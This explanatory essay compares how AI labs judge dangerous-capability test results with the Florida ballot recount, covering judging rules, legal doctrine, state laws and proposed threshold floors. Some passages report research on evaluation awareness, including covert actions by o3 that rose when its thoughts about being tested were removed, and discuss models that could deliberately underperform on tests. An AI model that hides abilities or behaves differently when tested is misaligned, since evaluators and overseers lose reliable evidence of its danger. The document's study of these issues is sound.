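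The harness is the main exception. Both the network and OpenAI distinguish between comparing models under equal conditions and finding the most that each can do. A shared harness suits comparison under equal conditions but may understate what a model can do if it needs different tools or a different kind of memory. For a threshold decision, each lab should use the strongest harness it can reasonably build, and should describe that harness. Any comparison is then between combinations of model and harness, which are also what an attacker would use.

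Before the final runs, labs have to decide when they will stop testing and how they will treat the kinds of unclear run they can foresee. Without a set stopping point, a lab could keep testing until it sees a success, and so eventually flag any model with a success rate above zero, or it could stop before the first success. Registering the plan in advance is best practice, according to the network's guidance.

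Harnesses and prompts are harder to set in advance because evaluators improve them by trial and error. The network's solution is to tune them on one group of tasks and report results from another, typically 20 to 30 percent of the total, that nobody looked at during tuning. The Last Ones can't be split this way because it is a single task. If an evaluator spends weeks improving a harness on that task and then reports a score on it, the score partly reflects how well the harness was tuned to the task.

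Labs could make their results easier to compare by publishing more than a final score. AISI recommends showing performance at every token budget up to the limit, so that readers can compare two labs at the largest budget both used. Labs could also keep full records of each run and share them with a trusted reviewer, who could score both labs' runs by the same rule, though the records would not show what a model would have done with more tokens.

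## Where evaluations resemble ballots and where they do not

No court or scholar appears to have applied *Bush v. Gore* to AI evaluation, so the comparison depends on the strength of its separate arguments, and it mostly fails as a matter of law.

### What the law covers

The Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause restrains states, so a private developer that judges two similar test results differently cannot violate it. This is true even in California, where large developers must follow their own published frameworks, since courts don't treat a company as part of the state merely because the state regulates it. Federal agencies have a similar duty of equal treatment, which courts derive from the Fifth Amendment. Britain's AI Security Institute has no duty under either amendment.

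A developer could have an equal protection claim once an American government acts on an evaluation. Suppose a state licensed powerful models and refused any that succeeded in at least 30 percent of simulated attacks. Two developers each submit a model that succeeds unaided in two of ten attacks and in a third only after a hint. If the state's examiners count the hinted run as a failure for the first developer and a success for the second, only the second is refused a license. That developer could argue that the state had treated two similar applicants differently for no reason.

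Courts have almost always declined to extend *Bush v. Gore* beyond elections, so the developer would have to rely on ordinary equal protection law. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a homeowner complained that her village had demanded a wider strip of land from her than from her neighbors before connecting her to the water supply. The justices let her sue, but a plaintiff like her has to show that officials treated her differently on purpose and without any rational basis. A licensing agency could usually find a reason, such as the hint being more obvious in one test than in the other. Florida's voters had a stronger claim because voting, unlike selling an AI model, is a fundamental right.

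Equal protection has already come up in a dispute over a state AI law, but the argument there concerned which groups the law favored, not how officials judge unclear evidence. In April 2026 the Justice Department moved to join a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado. It argued that the state violated the Equal Protection Clause by making AI companies prevent unintentional differences in how their products affect people of different races and sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. Colorado had repealed the law by July, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

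Administrative law fits better. A court can set aside a federal agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency did not give a reasoned explanation for it. Anthropic won on this ground, among others, in August 2026. The Department of War had labeled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its only remaining claim was that officials could not trust the company. The officials' whole rationale was in a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The judge also held that they had denied Anthropic due process by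 acting before it could respond.

Anthropic's case was extreme, because the judge found that officials were punishing the company for criticizing them. A dispute over flavored e-cigarette liquids is closer to ordinary evaluation. Manufacturers seeking permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell the liquids complained that the agency changed the evidence it wanted after giving them guidance. A federal appeals court agreed and called the change a "surprise switcheroo", the National Law Review reports. In April 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that finding in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*. The justices thought the FDA's refusals were consistent enough with its guidance, which was ambiguous and full of caveats.

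The justices applied the "change-in-position" doctrine, under which a court asks whether an agency changed its policy and, if so, whether it gave a good reason. Carlton Fields' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* explains that they left other questions undecided, including whether the law was too vague and whether the FDA should have set its requirements through formal rulemaking.

Vagueness was the main defect in Florida's recount, but it protected the FDA. A manufacturer cannot easily prove that an agency abandoned a position it never clearly took. A developer judged under a threshold like "significantly helps a novice" would have the same difficulty.

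In each of these cases, the company claims that the government was too harsh. People whom a model might harm have a much weaker claim if an agency is too lenient, since courts rarely find a constitutional duty to protect people from private companies. They would usually have to wait until they were hurt and then sue the developer. Under a new California law, the state will designate private organizations to assess AI risks (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). In a lawsuit over harm, a court may treat an audit under the law's standards as relevant but not conclusive. Litigation would therefore mostly correct false alarms, even though a missed danger is usually the worse mistake.

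### Where the comparison holds

The majority in *Bush v. Gore* thought Florida could write a rule for judging ballots because its counters faced "recurring circumstances". AI evaluators also face recurring problems. Models refuse questions, need hints, run out of tokens, or give a correct answer that the scoring software rejects because of an extra space. Evaluators can write a rule for each of these before testing begins. But a model can also find a shortcut nobody has seen before, a problem that punch cards don't present, so advance rules will settle a smaller share of the hard cases in AI testing than they would have in Florida.

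The people judging the evidence also have a stake in the result. Party affiliation measurably affected what NORC's coders saw on Florida's ballots, even after screening, and an AI developer's staff have salaries and shares that depend on releasing models. The risk of bias may be greater at a lab, because observers from both parties watched Florida's counters, while often nobody on a lab's testing team wants the opposite result. Hiring an outside evaluator helps, though the developer usually chooses and pays it. Under SB 813, a designated organization may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but not fees that depend on the outcome.

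Florida's ballot counters and AI developers have both changed or reinterpreted rules partway through. A Hoover Institution essay published a year after the ruling called it "a recipe for disaster" to settle election disputes after people know which candidate will benefit. It recommended settling them behind a "veil of ignorance", before anyone knows whom a rule will favor.

Fixing a rule in advance protects less against bias in an AI evaluation than in an election, unless someone other than the developer helps to write it. Both campaigns in Florida misjudged which ballots would help them, because a generous rule for counting dented ballots could favor either candidate. A developer can hardly make that mistake, since counting an unclear run as a failure always makes a model look less capable, and so easier to release. A developer that sets the rule early won't know whether the rule will decide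 a particular case, but it will still know which result the rule favors.

Recounts and evaluations are also both done under time pressure. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that "The press of time does not diminish the constitutional concern", and then stopped the recount because of a deadline. Florida's deadline came from federal law. Labs have less of an excuse because they set their own launch dates and can move them, though they may lose customers to a competitor. Outside evaluators can't move the date, and they often get the shortest time. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in the week before its release.

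### Voters, totals and legal votes

The majority objected to Florida's recount because a state may not "value one person's vote over that of another". No one's vote depends on a test run, and an evaluator can discard a run spoiled by a software fault and try again, whereas an election official who discards a ballot may be taking away someone's only vote. If two labs score hints differently but both correctly find their models harmless, neither has wronged anyone.

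Evaluators still have reasons to treat similar runs alike. A score means little if the scoring rule varies from run to run, and an evaluator who can decide each case separately can steer the total toward a convenient result. The public's interest is in an accurate verdict, and consistency matters mainly because it improves accuracy and makes bias easier to detect. That is a weaker reason for consistency than a voter's right to equal treatment, and evaluators can set consistency aside when a different method would measure a model better.

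Another difference is that officials add ballots into one total, so some mistakes cancel out. If counters misread 100 dented cards, and each error is equally likely to help either candidate by one vote, the errors will typically shift the margin by about ten votes. If developers misjudge ten models, all ten have the wrong safeguards, and restricting one model needlessly does not offset giving a dangerous one too little protection.

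Inconsistency was unfair in Florida because every county's votes went into a single total. When Broward counted dents generously, every voter in a stricter county lost some influence over the result. One lab's leniency doesn't change the score of another lab's model, but it can affect the other lab's decisions, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind both allow for adjusting safeguards when a competitor's are weaker. The danger from AI models depends heavily on the most lenient judgment, because an attacker can choose the least protected model. Preventing very lax judgments is therefore more important than making every lab agree exactly.

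The state also partly decides what counts as a legal vote. The majority said that the votes eligible for certification were those "meeting the properly established legal requirements". If Florida's legislature had decided that dents never count, an official who rejected a dented card would have applied the law correctly, whatever the voter meant. A lab's scoring rule, however, doesn't change whether a model can break into a network. If every lab counted hinted runs as failures, but attackers could easily find the hints themselves, the labs' results would be consistent but would understate the danger.

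But whether a model has crossed a threshold is partly a matter of definition too. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and no experiment can show whether "many" means five or fifty. Developers could agree on a definition, just as a legislature could decide whether a dented chad counts as a vote, but they would still have to test the model to find out what it can do.

### Evidence that evaluators have to produce

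Florida's counters examined marks that voters had already made, while an AI evaluator has to produce the evidence by testing the model. Two labs could therefore apply the same judging rule correctly and still reach different verdicts because one tried harder to make its model succeed.

Florida had a small version of this problem. Officials would have had to use vote-counting machines to pick out the undervotes, which the machines were not designed to do. The majority noted that the secretary of state would first have to check any such use, and any new software for it, for accuracy. Even in a recount, then, equipment affected which ballots people examined. But unlike a harness, which can change what a model does, the equipment did not change what was on the ballots.

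A common rule can still cover the evaluator's effort if it sets a minimum but no maximum. For example, it could require a minimum token budget and at least two harnesses. Evaluators with a better method could still use it.

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that, unlike most earlier software, AI systems can produce different outputs from the same input. A dented ballot card will have the same dent tomorrow if people handle it carefully, but a model may fail a test today and pass it tomorrow. A single run therefore shows less about a model than a single look shows about a ballot.

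Evaluators can at least repeat a flawed test, as OpenAI did with its browser attack, whereas Florida could not ask its voters to vote again.

Repeating tests can also introduce bias. Suppose a model would exceed a developer's threshold in 60 percent of test series. A developer that accepts the first result will clear the model 40 percent of the time. If it repeats an unfavorable series once and uses the better result, it will clear the model 64 percent of the time, and with up to two repeats, 78 percent. This can happen even if every series follows the judging rule exactly, so the developer also needs a rule for when it may repeat a series, and it should report every series it ran. Repeating tests also cannot prevent harm once the developer has released a model's weights.

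### When developers and models know the rule

Knowing the rule usually helps in an election, because voters can mark their ballots properly and campaigns can drop challenges they expect to lose, as they did in Minnesota. But it can make an AI test less reliable. A developer that knows which 50 questions will be used to judge whether its model is dangerous could train the model to refuse or fail them while leaving most of the underlying ability intact. This could also happen by accident if the questions appeared in the model's safety training data.

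This is the best argument against fixed rules, but leaving the rules open also allows gaming. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe that new benchmarks appear constantly and that there is little agreement about which ones suit which purpose. A company can therefore choose a test that gives the result it wants, whereas with a fixed test it would have to change the model's performance.

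Evaluators can avoid much of this by publishing the judging rule and keeping the tasks secret. A developer can then know how the evaluator will treat refusals, hints and shortcuts, and what score will count as crossing the threshold, without seeing the tasks. Before testing, the evaluator could give the tasks and the rule to a trusted outsider, who could later confirm that neither had changed. But other researchers cannot check whether secret tasks are any good, and evaluators have to keep writing new ones as old ones leak.

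Hiding the tasks from the developer doesn't prevent a model from recognizing that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, calls this "evaluation awareness" and describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent when they removed thoughts about being tested, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent when they inserted such thoughts.

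Models don't always put this awareness into words. Anthropic studied the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for spoken awareness. An evaluator who read only the model's reasoning would have missed most cases.

The o3 experiment concerned propensity. It shows that the model behaved worse when it was not thinking about tests, but not that it hid any skills. Still, a model that can recognize a test could underperform selectively under any judging rule. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to models' raw reasoning and internal activity, to versions with fewer safety restrictions, and to any tools that developers use to reduce evaluation awareness in their own tests. Apollo tests models itself and would benefit from that access, but the experiment supports its request, because the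 researchers had to edit the model's reasoning to run it. Shared rules about access may therefore be more useful here than shared rules about scoring.

### One shared test or several

Weidinger and colleagues argue that AI evaluations cannot be "one size fits all", and that evaluators should combine several methods because no single instrument is perfect. In their example of misinformation, evaluators can check a model's accuracy from its answers, but they need studies of people to learn whether anyone believes a false answer, and they have to look at wider social systems to see how it spreads. Similarly, a quiz can test what a model knows about making a weapon, but only a study with people can show whether a novice can use its advice.

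This seems to favor letting each lab use its own tests, but variety helps only if each model undergoes several. Suppose three labs have equally dangerous models, and there are three tests, each with an independent 10 percent chance of a blind spot that hides the danger in all three models.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one dangerous model passes |
|---|---|
| Each lab uses a different test | 27% |
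| All three labs use the same test | 10% |
| Every model takes all three tests, and one alarm is enough | 0.1% |

When three labs each use a different test, an attacker is more likely to find a dangerous model that passed than when the labs share one test. But if the shared test has a blind spot, all three models pass, and the labs have no other results that could indicate a problem. Giving every model all three tests is much safer than either approach.

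Real tests are less independent than this. A model that deliberately underperformed could pass all three, so the last figure is much too optimistic. Combining tests also produces more false alarms. If each test had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly flagging a group of harmless models, and one alarm were enough to restrict the group, it would be restricted 27 percent of the time. Running more tests takes more money and computing, too. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a large set of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 for access to commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialized chips for the open ones.

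Evaluators who use several tests also need a rule for combining results that disagree, as NORC did for its three coders. Labs can use different tests and still share a rule for what happens when one test indicates danger and another does not.

### Unequal mistakes and moving thresholds

Counting a dent that the voter didn't mean as a vote adds one vote to a candidate's total, and rejecting a real vote takes one away. If the two mistakes are equally bad, officials should count a dent whenever it is more likely than not to be a vote. The costs are rarely equal for a dangerous model. If p is the probability that a model is dangerous, M the cost of missing the danger and F the cost of a false alarm, then stronger safeguards are worthwhile on average when

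p × M > (1 − p) × F

or, equivalently, when p is greater than F / (F + M). If a missed danger costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, developers should add the safeguards whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2 percent.

Nobody knows M or F well enough to calculate a real threshold. But the calculation shows why "cannot rule it out" is a reasonable standard for an AI model, although it would be a poor one for a dent in a ballot. This difference justifies a different rule for AI models, but it doesn't justify applying that rule inconsistently. Two labs that privately use different values of M could judge the same evidence in opposite ways, and outsiders could not tell why.

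Thresholds also have to change as people learn more. Weidinger and colleagues use the histories of car safety and temperature measurement to show this. The car industry first blamed accidents on drivers, and regulators turned to seatbelts and car design only later. European regulators then expanded the idea of a safe car to include protecting pedestrians and cyclists. Early thermometers gave conflicting readings, and the effort to make them agree taught scientists more about temperature itself. If everyone had adopted the first thermometer as a permanent standard, they might never have noticed the disagreement that revealed its faults.

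Dangerous-capability tests are probably closer to early thermometers than to modern ones, so a permanent rule for judging their results would be a mistake. But a rule can change between models without changing in the middle of judging one. Florida's legislature could revise its definition of a vote after every election. Developers can revise their rules between models, and they can go further by scoring the old model under the new rule, or the new model under both, so that readers can see how much of a change in the verdict came from the rule. Similarly, the change-in-position doctrine lets an agency change its position if it gives a good reason.

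### Who writes the rule

The majority in *Bush v. Gore* emphasized that a state court had "the power to assure uniformity", but nobody has that power over all AI developers. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on December 6 that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by January 31, 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and each company will hire its own auditor. Under SB 813, too, each organization that applies for designation will propose its own benchmarks and methods, and developers don't have to use any of them.

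Differences between labs can still do harm, even though the lack of a common authority makes it harder to blame anyone for them. A single lab does have such an authority. OpenAI's leaders can make sure that every team scores hints the same way and that the company judges its next model by the rule it used for the last one. If they don't, they are in much the same position as the Florida judges, who could have given every county the same instructions but didn't. The same is true of a government institute that tests models from several companies.

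Labs could also agree on common rules among themselves, but Abdu and Jacobs give a reason to be wary of that. A technical standard, in the usual sense, is a procedure that experts have agreed on, often through a recognized body with rules for representing those affected. In most industries, such a body sets the standard before evaluators check products against it. Abdu and Jacobs argue that in AI, the evaluations come first and take the place of the standard. Companies and governments then describe these tests in the language of standards, which makes them seem neutral and widely accepted.

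Abdu and Jacobs think this gives companies power over policy, because a company that writes a test for some danger comes to look like an authority on it, and which harms matter becomes a technical question for the company's staff. They quote Senate testimony in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI with planes and cars but said the science of testing AI was in its infancy. In their reading, the comparison makes testing look like the right way to govern AI, and the immature science becomes a reason to delay regulation and fund more research. Amodei was right that the science was immature, but saying so could also serve Anthropic's interests.

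Abdu and Jacobs think that making evaluations more like standards would not solve the problem by itself, because it could give even more authority to tests whose political choices nobody has debated. Companies have also used standards against competitors, for instance by backing complicated ones that newcomers can't afford to meet. Abdu and Jacobs want governments to ensure that real standards come before evaluations and that representatives of the public help write both.

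Their essay is mainly about how companies and officials talk, and it doesn't show that any government dropped or weakened a rule because someone had called a test a standard. But the criticism also applies to the comparison with ballots. Florida's canvassing boards were made up of public officials whose authority came from a statute. Comparing a developer's staff with them can wrongly suggest that the staff have public authority. The majority also wanted Florida to adopt its standards "after opportunity for argument". A rule that five labs wrote in private could be specific, uniform and unchanging and still not meet that condition.

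### What remains of the four demands

The demand for a specific rule applies to evaluations with little change. The law professor Sunstein (2020) explains that the problem in Florida was the lack of specific standards for applying the general standard of voter intent, not the general standard itself. A developer can likewise keep a general threshold, such as significant help to a novice, if it also says how it will score the kinds of unclear runs it expects.

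For unexpected cases, a developer needs a procedure instead. Minnesota's officials judged absentee ballots without knowing which candidate would benefit. A developer can't hide from a reviewer that scoring a disputed run as a failure makes the model look safer. But it can withhold the model's name and total score, and mix the run with others from older models, so the reviewer doesn't know whether the decision will matter.

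Uniformity still makes sense for the meaning of words like "many", for the treatment of hints, refusals and shortcuts, and for everything one lab or institute does across the models it tests. It makes less sense for elicitation, where a shared minimum is better than a shared method, or for the choice of tests, where variety is useful as long as each model is given several. The most dangerous inconsistency is one lab releasing a model with light safeguards when every other lab would restrict it, and labs can prevent that without identical thresholds.

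A developer can meet the demand for a fixed rule by keeping the rule unchanged between seeing a model's results and reaching a verdict on that model. It can revise the rule for the next model if it gives reasons. Evaluations can also allow an exception that elections cannot, since any change during a vote count helps one candidate and hurts the other. If testers discover a danger their rule overlooked, they should be able to tighten it immediately, because a temporary false alarm is usually easier to correct than a mistaken release. They should not be able to loosen it for the model they are judging, however good the reason. If the rule was too strict, they can say so, fix it and test the model again.

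Developers are furthest from meeting the demand for review. Stevens was willing to rely on a single impartial magistrate to settle Florida's disputes, but no one has the equivalent role for AI models. An outside reviewer can still do much of a magistrate's job without legal power over the labs. The reviewer would need the complete records of the disputed runs, enough access to repeat them, and the right to publish a disagreement. To affect the decision to release a model, the review also has to finish before the release, but the companies' pledges to the White House set no deadline for auditors to finish.

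## Rules and proposals for common standards

A common rule could cover what developers report, how evaluators run their tests, which results cross a threshold, or who makes the final decision. Existing laws deal mostly with reporting, and official guidance deals with test procedures. Common capability thresholds exist only as proposals. The largest American developers are about to hire outside auditors, but each company will choose its own.

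### What developers have to report

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. Developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

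The law defines catastrophic risk the same way for every developer, as a risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But each company decides how capable a model must be before it poses such a risk. As Anterola and colleagues point out, California can penalize a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but not for failing to meet a shared minimum standard.

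This gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that commits to adding safeguards whenever a model completes 30 percent of simulated attacks will break the law if it ignores that result, but one that commits to act when a model is "sufficiently" dangerous has room to argue, as OpenAI did over the ambiguous wording of its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. That requirement alone doesn't stop a company from loosening a threshold after seeing a model's results, releasing the model, and explaining the change a few weeks later.

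New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that Illinois has a similar framework. They describe the approach as trusting companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. Lawmakers may entrench a bad policy if they act too early or leave people unprotected if they wait. Ziosi and colleagues think SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules.

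That plan is sensible, but lawmakers will learn much less if they can't compare companies' reports. A law could require a standard set of details, such as those in the STREAM checklist, and still let companies choose their own thresholds.

### Shared test procedures

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. A company that signs the code agrees to define tiers of risk in terms of measurable capabilities, but it chooses the tiers itself. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused.

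The code sets stricter requirements for tests. Evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes in its guidance. Internal validity means that a result reflects what the model can do rather than a fault in the test, such as a secret file left in a log. External validity means that the result holds outside the test. Reproducibility means that someone else can repeat the test and get the same result. Two labs could meet all three requirements and still disagree about whether to count a run in which the model received a hint.

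The network's guidance, published in July 2026, comes closer to a common judging rule because it calls for scoring every model's answers the same way. It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and grade the answers automatically. Under the guidance, they should define what they want to measure before they start, check that the test measures it, and document every change to prompts or scoring and its effect on the results.

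Much of this builds on AI 800-2, guidance on automated benchmarks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The network takes three design principles from it: results should be comparable, tests should resemble real use as far as practical, and evaluators should weigh thoroughness against cost. NIST's guidance covers in more detail how to match a benchmark to its purpose and how to test AI agents. Evaluators don't have to follow either document.

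The network's guidance leaves out most of the evidence that has decided difficult cases. It does not cover tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps people, or specialist assessments, although the network says many of its practices apply to agents too. OpenAI relied heavily on agent tests when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, and Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 drew on a study with human participants. The guidance also does not cover how to interpret results, so two evaluators could follow it exactly, get the same score, and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

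The network recognizes that standardizing automated tests first may lead evaluators to favor whatever a machine can easily score, even if it is a poor measure of the ability they care about. A multiple-choice quiz about laboratory work is much easier to standardize than a study in which novices try to do the work.

### A minimum floor

In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, before anyone had asked them to adopt a common threshold, companies promised to define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Each company then wrote its own thresholds. An expert survey on thresholds that year had 166 respondents, but it is now mainly of historical interest because they answered before SB 53 existed and Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4.

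The most detailed proposal for a shared threshold is the floor in Anterola and colleagues' July 2026 paper. No developer could set its own threshold above the floor, though any could act earlier, and all would measure it the same way.

| Danger | What would trigger the floor | Can developers use it yet? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Any full completion of The Last Ones, with a fixed harness, 100 million tokens per run and a number of runs chosen in advance | Yes, but nobody can enforce it |
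| Biological weapons | A large estimated rise in the chance of a successful attack, coming from its hardest stages | No |
| Automated AI research | AI progress at least five times faster than its past trend, for at least three months | Yes, with doubts about the measure |

**Cyberattacks.** Anterola and colleagues set the threshold at any full completion of The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack. They chose this because no model had completed it before 2026, so the first success marked a real change in ability. Developers would also find this threshold harder to dispute than a success rate such as 5 percent, which someone would have to justify. The confidence-interval test they attach to the rule adds nothing, since a single success always passes it. They also fix the token budget so that a lab can't avoid the threshold by stopping its runs early.

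Of two models from April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, added safeguards and started a program to give trusted users more access. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so it did not require Anthropic to act. The floor would have required both companies to strengthen their safeguards.

The proposal requires each lab to fix its number of runs in advance, but Anterola and colleagues don't say how many. A common floor also requires every lab to use the same number, because the chance of seeing a rare success depends on it. Since a fixed harness may not suit every model, labs would also have to test each model in the best harness they can build and act on the higher of the two results.

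The lowest level of the floor is also out of date for the leading models. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra was breaking into the much harder Zero Energy network on every attempt. The first completion of The Last Ones can still serve as a warning for developers some months behind, including those that release their models' weights. Anterola and colleagues propose higher levels for models that find software flaws on their own and for those that carry out whole attacks on hardened targets. To measure the first ability, they suggest CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on real flaws, but they do not give a score that would trigger action.

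They also estimate how much harm the floor might prevent. Public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year in expected harm. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 percent of what public access allows. The estimate excludes any help AI might give defenders. About 73 percent of the harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, and if better defenses canceled out all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain.

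Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves and describe the results as illustrative. They base the floor only on the change from no completions to some, not on these dollar figures. Errors in the estimates therefore do not affect the floor, but the trigger has no measured connection to harm. A completed attack on an undefended network is good evidence of a new ability, but much weaker evidence that the ability will cause severe damage.

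**Biological weapons.** Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence cannot yet support a floor for biology. They divide an attack into stages, from choosing a pathogen to spreading it, and multiply the chances of success:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance of completing one stage after completing the earlier ones. Suppose a novice has a 50 percent chance of making a workable plan and then a 5 percent chance of completing the practical work, for an overall chance of 2.5 percent. A model that guarantees a workable plan but doesn't help in the laboratory raises the overall chance only to 5 percent. A model that doesn't help with planning but raises the chance of completing the practical work to 25 percent brings the overall chance to 12.5 percent.

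Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, and models have already reached the top scores on some of them. Anterola and colleagues found no test specific to delivering a weapon. The practical stages may also protect people less than the formula suggests, because an attacker may be able to obtain a pathogen in several ways. If three independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27 percent.

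Estimates for biology are also much harder to check. Researchers can compare a cyber estimate with records of real break-ins, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that experts have to imagine them. The few studies with people are ambiguous. In Anterola and colleagues' account of Anthropic's expert trials, participants' raw scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, both below the doubling that Anthropic had chosen in advance as its warning sign. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the changes could be due to chance. Opus 4.6 could also have recognized the trial and held back.

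Agreeing on wording would not be enough to give labs a common threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already describe their lower biological thresholds in similar terms. But in April 2026 Anthropic said its lower threshold was so loosely specified that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed it. It also said that "many models already" met a literal reading of its higher threshold, for novel weapons, and that this reading did not match the danger its policy was meant to address.

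For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues looked for a threshold that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all in effect accepted. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, which over a year adds 12 months of progress beyond the old trend. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months". If that means three months, it also adds 12 months of progress, since (5 − 1) × 3 = 12. Anterola and colleagues chose the fivefold rate for the floor, which is compatible with Google DeepMind's vaguer "substantially accelerating".

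The rules differ even though their totals match. A company whose progress doubled for a whole year would meet Anthropic's threshold but never trigger the floor. A floor that every company already accepts is easy to adopt, but it can be no stricter than the most permissive company's policy.

To measure progress, Anterola and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A company would compare two of its models released at least three months apart. If C is a model's score, t its release date and r₀ the company's past rate of improvement, the floor is triggered when

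(C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁) ≥ 5 × r₀

Anthropic's score rose from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 161 for Claude Mythos Preview in 134 days, or about 44 points a year. Its earlier rate was about 16 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast, well short of five times. Anthropic gained about seven months of additional progress, compared with the 12 months that both companies' thresholds imply.

This shows that outsiders could apply the rule, but Anterola and colleagues acknowledge several problems. The score can rise faster because a company bought more computing power rather than because AI did the research. They reply that unusually fast progress may call for precautions whatever the cause. The score also lags, since a new model's score reflects research done before that model could help. A company could delay a release to stay under the limit, and the choice of benchmarks could affect the result.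 Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview came from its own version of the index, which used different benchmarks from Epoch's.

### Who would make the final decision

The European Commission comes closest to being a common judge. Since August 2026, the AI Act has given it the power to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anterola and colleagues suggest that the EU's code of practice, or a successor to SB 53, could make their floor enforceable. But the code lets each company set its own tiers, so the Commission would first need a common threshold to enforce.

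The United States has chosen voluntary audits. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company should have: controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards.

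Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers the move toward self-regulation a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, says that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies can reduce the risks. Developers' past decisions give each side some support. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken costly precautions that no law required, but OpenAI also settled an ambiguity in its own favor when a release depended on the answer.

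The companies have since set dates for these steps. Stan reports that by December 31, 2026, when their outside auditors are due, each company will also form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, when the minimum internal standards for those controls are due, each aims to hold a meeting of its board committee. The six companies could meet that deadline with six different standards, so these standards do not guarantee a common minimum.

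Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an audit, what counts as independence, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. An auditor might agree to examine only a few risks, and customers might mistake its favorable report for approval of the whole system. An auditor might also assess controls it had helped design. The accord's schedule makes this conflict of interest more likely, because companies must hire auditors a month before the standards are due and may ask the auditors to help write them.

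Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business relationships, published methods and independent checks on their work. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both have an interest in the outcome, because strict accreditation would favor established auditing firms like Desai's. That doesn't make their argument wrong, but rules about qualifications would not remove an auditor's incentive to please the developer paying for the audit. A public body could weaken that incentive by assigning auditors to companies, or by having a second auditor re-score a sample of the disputed runs.

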